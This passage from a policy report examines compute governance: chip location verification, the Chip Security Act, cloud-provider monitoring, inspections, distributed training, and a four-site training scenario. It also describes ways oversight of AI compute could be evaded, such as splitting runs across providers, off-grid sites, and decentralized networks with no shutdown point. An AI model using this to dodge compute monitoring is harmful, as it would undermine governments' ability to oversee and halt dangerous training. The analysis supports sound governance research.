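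The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, also considers about twenty miles the best achievable accuracy, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it might not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor, just across the strait, and it can't identify a building. The method also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

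*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that the method's developers have demonstrated it on H100s. Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, is already in use. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it combines server data with message travel times and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Those GPUs are probably around 1 percent of the world's AI compute.

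On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would expand its use of Fleet Intelligence by requiring it at "neoclouds" outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out. Nvidia hasn't given a start date, and a tool that customers install may do little to find chips whose owners never signed up.

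### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

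On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the package includes the MATCH Act and a third bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress hadn't yet voted on the final package.

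Even if the act passes, some chips may not get a timing check. The draft would allow facility inspections or written statements from companies instead, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Written statements would add little to what a registry already contains.

The chip industry's trade group, which includes Nvidia, has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. However, its decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least basic location checks are practical.

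Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that new location features could give attackers another way into the systems that use the chips. The risk probably depends on the design, since a chip that only answers a timing message gives attackers less to exploit than one that accepts remote commands. Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that location checks would let officials approve more exports by making them more confident that the chips would stay where they were sent.

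### What can cloud providers see?

Many developers rent their compute, so the owner of the chips is often the first to know that someone is using a large number of them. Governments could require cloud providers to verify a customer's identity, owners and purpose, much as banks do. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order included a requirement to verify the identity of foreign customers. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such checks.

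Providers already keep much of the relevant information for billing, including which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them. Ansari rates monitoring these records as possible now. Software can also recognize AI training from power and network data, with 95 percent accuracy in tests on ten types of model. But the tests assumed a cooperative provider, and accuracy falls when a customer divides its training among several companies.

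Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert as the total approaches a legal threshold. At 30 percent of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 47 million H100-hours. A provider could count these hours without reading the customer's data or code.

Such a count works well only if one provider supplies most of the compute. When several providers each supply part of it, they need to share their figures, perhaps through a regulator. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that a government program could organize this.

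Nvidia may soon be able to tell when one customer is renting from several cloud providers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs. Nvidia could also take chips back from a data center that falls behind schedule, which would favor sites that already have power. Nvidia hasn't published these terms, and a government that relied on them would be depending on a company that profits from selling more chips.

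### Developers and inspectors

Duties on developers depend least on where the compute is, because a law can cover all the compute used for a model. Barnett recommends that developers also report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and that governments protect employees who report violations. These duties work best where the developer has staff, customers or assets that the government can reach. A foreign company with none of these may have little to lose by ignoring the law.

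Whistleblowers can also help expose illegal chip sales. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

Inspections are the hardest control to carry out abroad. Seven of the eight proposals call for inspectors at monitored data centers, and six allow inspectors to demand a visit to a suspicious site. Both kinds of inspection need the host government's consent. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But Barnett doesn't expect today's leaders to agree to similar inspections unless they come to see AI as much more dangerous than they do now.

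### Which kinds of training weaken these controls?

Kryś and colleagues warn that training across many locations could cause three problems for governments. Developers could divide the work among providers so that none sees the whole run ("compute structuring"). Smaller sites could be harder to detect, and there might be no single place to shut a system down. These problems apply very differently to a large company that links its own campuses and to a network of volunteers.

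| Problem | One company, its own sites | One company, several cloud providers | Decentralized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provider sees the whole run | No, because the company owns every site | Yes, unless providers share records | Yes |
| Compute is harder to detect | Slightly, because the sites are still large | The buildings are visible, but the run is harder to recognize | Yes |
| Nobody can stop the whole run | No, if a government has authority over the company | No, if a government can reach the company or enough providers | Possibly |

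Electricity shortages mainly push companies toward linking their own sites, where these problems are mildest. Even if Microsoft trains one model across Wisconsin and Georgia, a regulator can send it a single order. Renting from several providers is more worrying because each provider may see only an ordinary customer. Kryś and colleagues think providers could look for unusual patterns in the data their sites exchange, but only if they share information. The researchers are unsure how likely anyone is to split a training run across providers.

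A fully decentralized network would be the hardest to stop because its computers would coordinate directly with one another, and the rest could continue if some went offline. There would be no company to fine or main server to seize. Running a model, not just training it, could also become this hard to stop. Kryś and colleagues note that developers of decentralized AI recognize this lack of an off switch but have no clear solution.

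These networks still have few resources. By mid-2025, the most prominent startups working on decentralized AI had raised about $145 million, less than half a percent of the estimated cost of Abilene.

The new methods reduce how much data the sites exchange, but not how much computation the training takes. A country short of chips therefore can't solve the problem by spreading the ones it has over more buildings. Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that compute no longer matters.

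For this reason, Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful. They suggest also considering a chip's memory speed and the equipment that connects chips within a server when setting the controls. Fast links between cities matter less under the new methods, but chips within a site still have to exchange data quickly.

### Is compute governance becoming impossible?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI. Three involve hardware: losing track of existing chips, losing track of new ones, and someone defeating the systems that monitor them. Others include distributed training, more efficient algorithms, lobbying by AI companies and a conflict between the United States and China.

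Barnett considers some of these changes much harder to reverse than others. A government could replace a faulty monitoring system or persuade a reluctant country to accept inspections. Recovering chips that had spread among thousands of owners would be difficult, and withdrawing a better algorithm once it was widely known would be almost impossible.

Better algorithms are probably the largest threat to rules based on compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, the table shows how soon developers could match it with 10^24 FLOP, and how many chips each run would take.

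| | Training compute | H100-equivalents for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | About 20,000 | 20 MW |
| In 13 months at the fastest rate, or about four years at the slowest | 10^24 FLOP | About 200 | 0.2 MW |

The power figures assume today's chips, so newer chips would need even less power. A run on 200 chips would be very hard for outsiders to find, even if every developer had unlimited electricity and kept all its chips on one campus.

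Barnett also points out that stopping a dangerous model from being trained is much easier than controlling it afterward. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a few GPUs can run the finished model. Developers keep many copies during training, and there is no reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted.

Today's frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips from a few suppliers, and BIS can require a license for those chips without regulating laptops. Controls on this training therefore avoid a broader objection from the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, that controlling AI compute would mean controlling computing in general. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise consider only AI chips, but leave open whether ordinary processors or gaming cards could also be used to break an agreement.

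Mueller's objection becomes stronger as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Barnett writes that compute-based governance would probably stop being feasible if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer GPU. A government that still tried to prevent such training would have to monitor an enormous number of ordinary computers.

Heim and Pilz are more optimistic, at least about frontier models. They told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough compute to train one, even across several sites, so governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Secretly connecting many smaller data centers would also require large, conspicuous fiber projects. Training methods that need less communication weaken this fiber argument, especially for reinforcement learning. The ownership argument is stronger, because spreading chips over more buildings doesn't increase the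 number of companies that can afford them.

Much of this disagreement comes from different goals. Heim and Pilz ask whether governments can track the companies with the most compute, which governments probably can do for now. Barnett asks whether governments could reliably prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, which is much harder. Barnett acknowledges that these concerns matter less for policies based on legal liability or company reports.

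Barnett's remedies, which also don't require halting AI development now, include tracking existing chips, building tamper-resistant location checks into new ones, keeping chipmaking concentrated, and steering small customers toward renting chips instead of buying them. Renting would keep more hardware in large data centers, but it would also give the biggest cloud companies more power over their smaller competitors. If distributed training improved, regulators could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters or restrict their memory, but this would require much more intrusive checks.

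### One model at four sites

Suppose an American developer can't get enough power in one place, so it trains a model at four sites of 150 megawatts each. It owns a grid-connected site in Ohio and an off-grid site in Texas, and rents the other two from local companies in the UAE and Malaysia. Each site has 150,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed, each site completes about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, for a total of about 3 × 10^27.

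| The rule applies to each... | What it would cover | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Every large site in a country that has the rule | That all four sites are training the same model |
| Developer | The whole run, including the work abroad | Compute that the developer doesn't report |
| Chip | All 600,000 H100-equivalents, their owners and their locations | What the chips are computing, unless the rule also requires a record of their work |

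Whether the run would exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP depends on how the rule is worded. All four sites would be within the cap if officials counted each one separately, but the run would be three times the cap if they counted by developer. A per-site rule could solve this by treating linked sites as one, as BIS's rule on remote access does.

The off-grid site is a problem mostly for officials who rely on electricity records. A registry would still list the site's chips, and a developer's report would still include the computing done there. Location checks could also work on the chips, because the site needs a data connection to train with the other three sites.

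Export controls would cover only the half of the chips that are abroad, so the American sites wouldn't need export licenses. Both foreign owners would normally need a license for new chips. The July rule for the UAE could exempt an approved owner there, such as G42, but only if the developer were approved too. If the developer were Chinese, the two foreign sites together would have about 400 times the remote-access threshold, and their owners would need a license to serve the developer.

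Because the sites exchange updates during training, records from one cooperative site could reveal the run and point to the other three. Inspectors would still need records from all four to confirm the total compute.

A registry would also help officials check the developer's report without entering the buildings. At peak speed, 600,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, so the reported run is plausible. If the developer reported only 10^26 FLOP, the registry wouldn't prove that it was lying, since the chips might have been doing other work, but officials would have good reason to ask what the chips had been doing.

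An American court could order the developer to stop training at all four sites. Malaysia or the UAE could close only the site on its own territory, and training might continue at the other three with three-quarters of the chips. If the developer were based in a country that refused to cooperate, the US government could still shut down the Ohio and Texas sites, but it would need help from the UAE and Malaysia to stop the other two.
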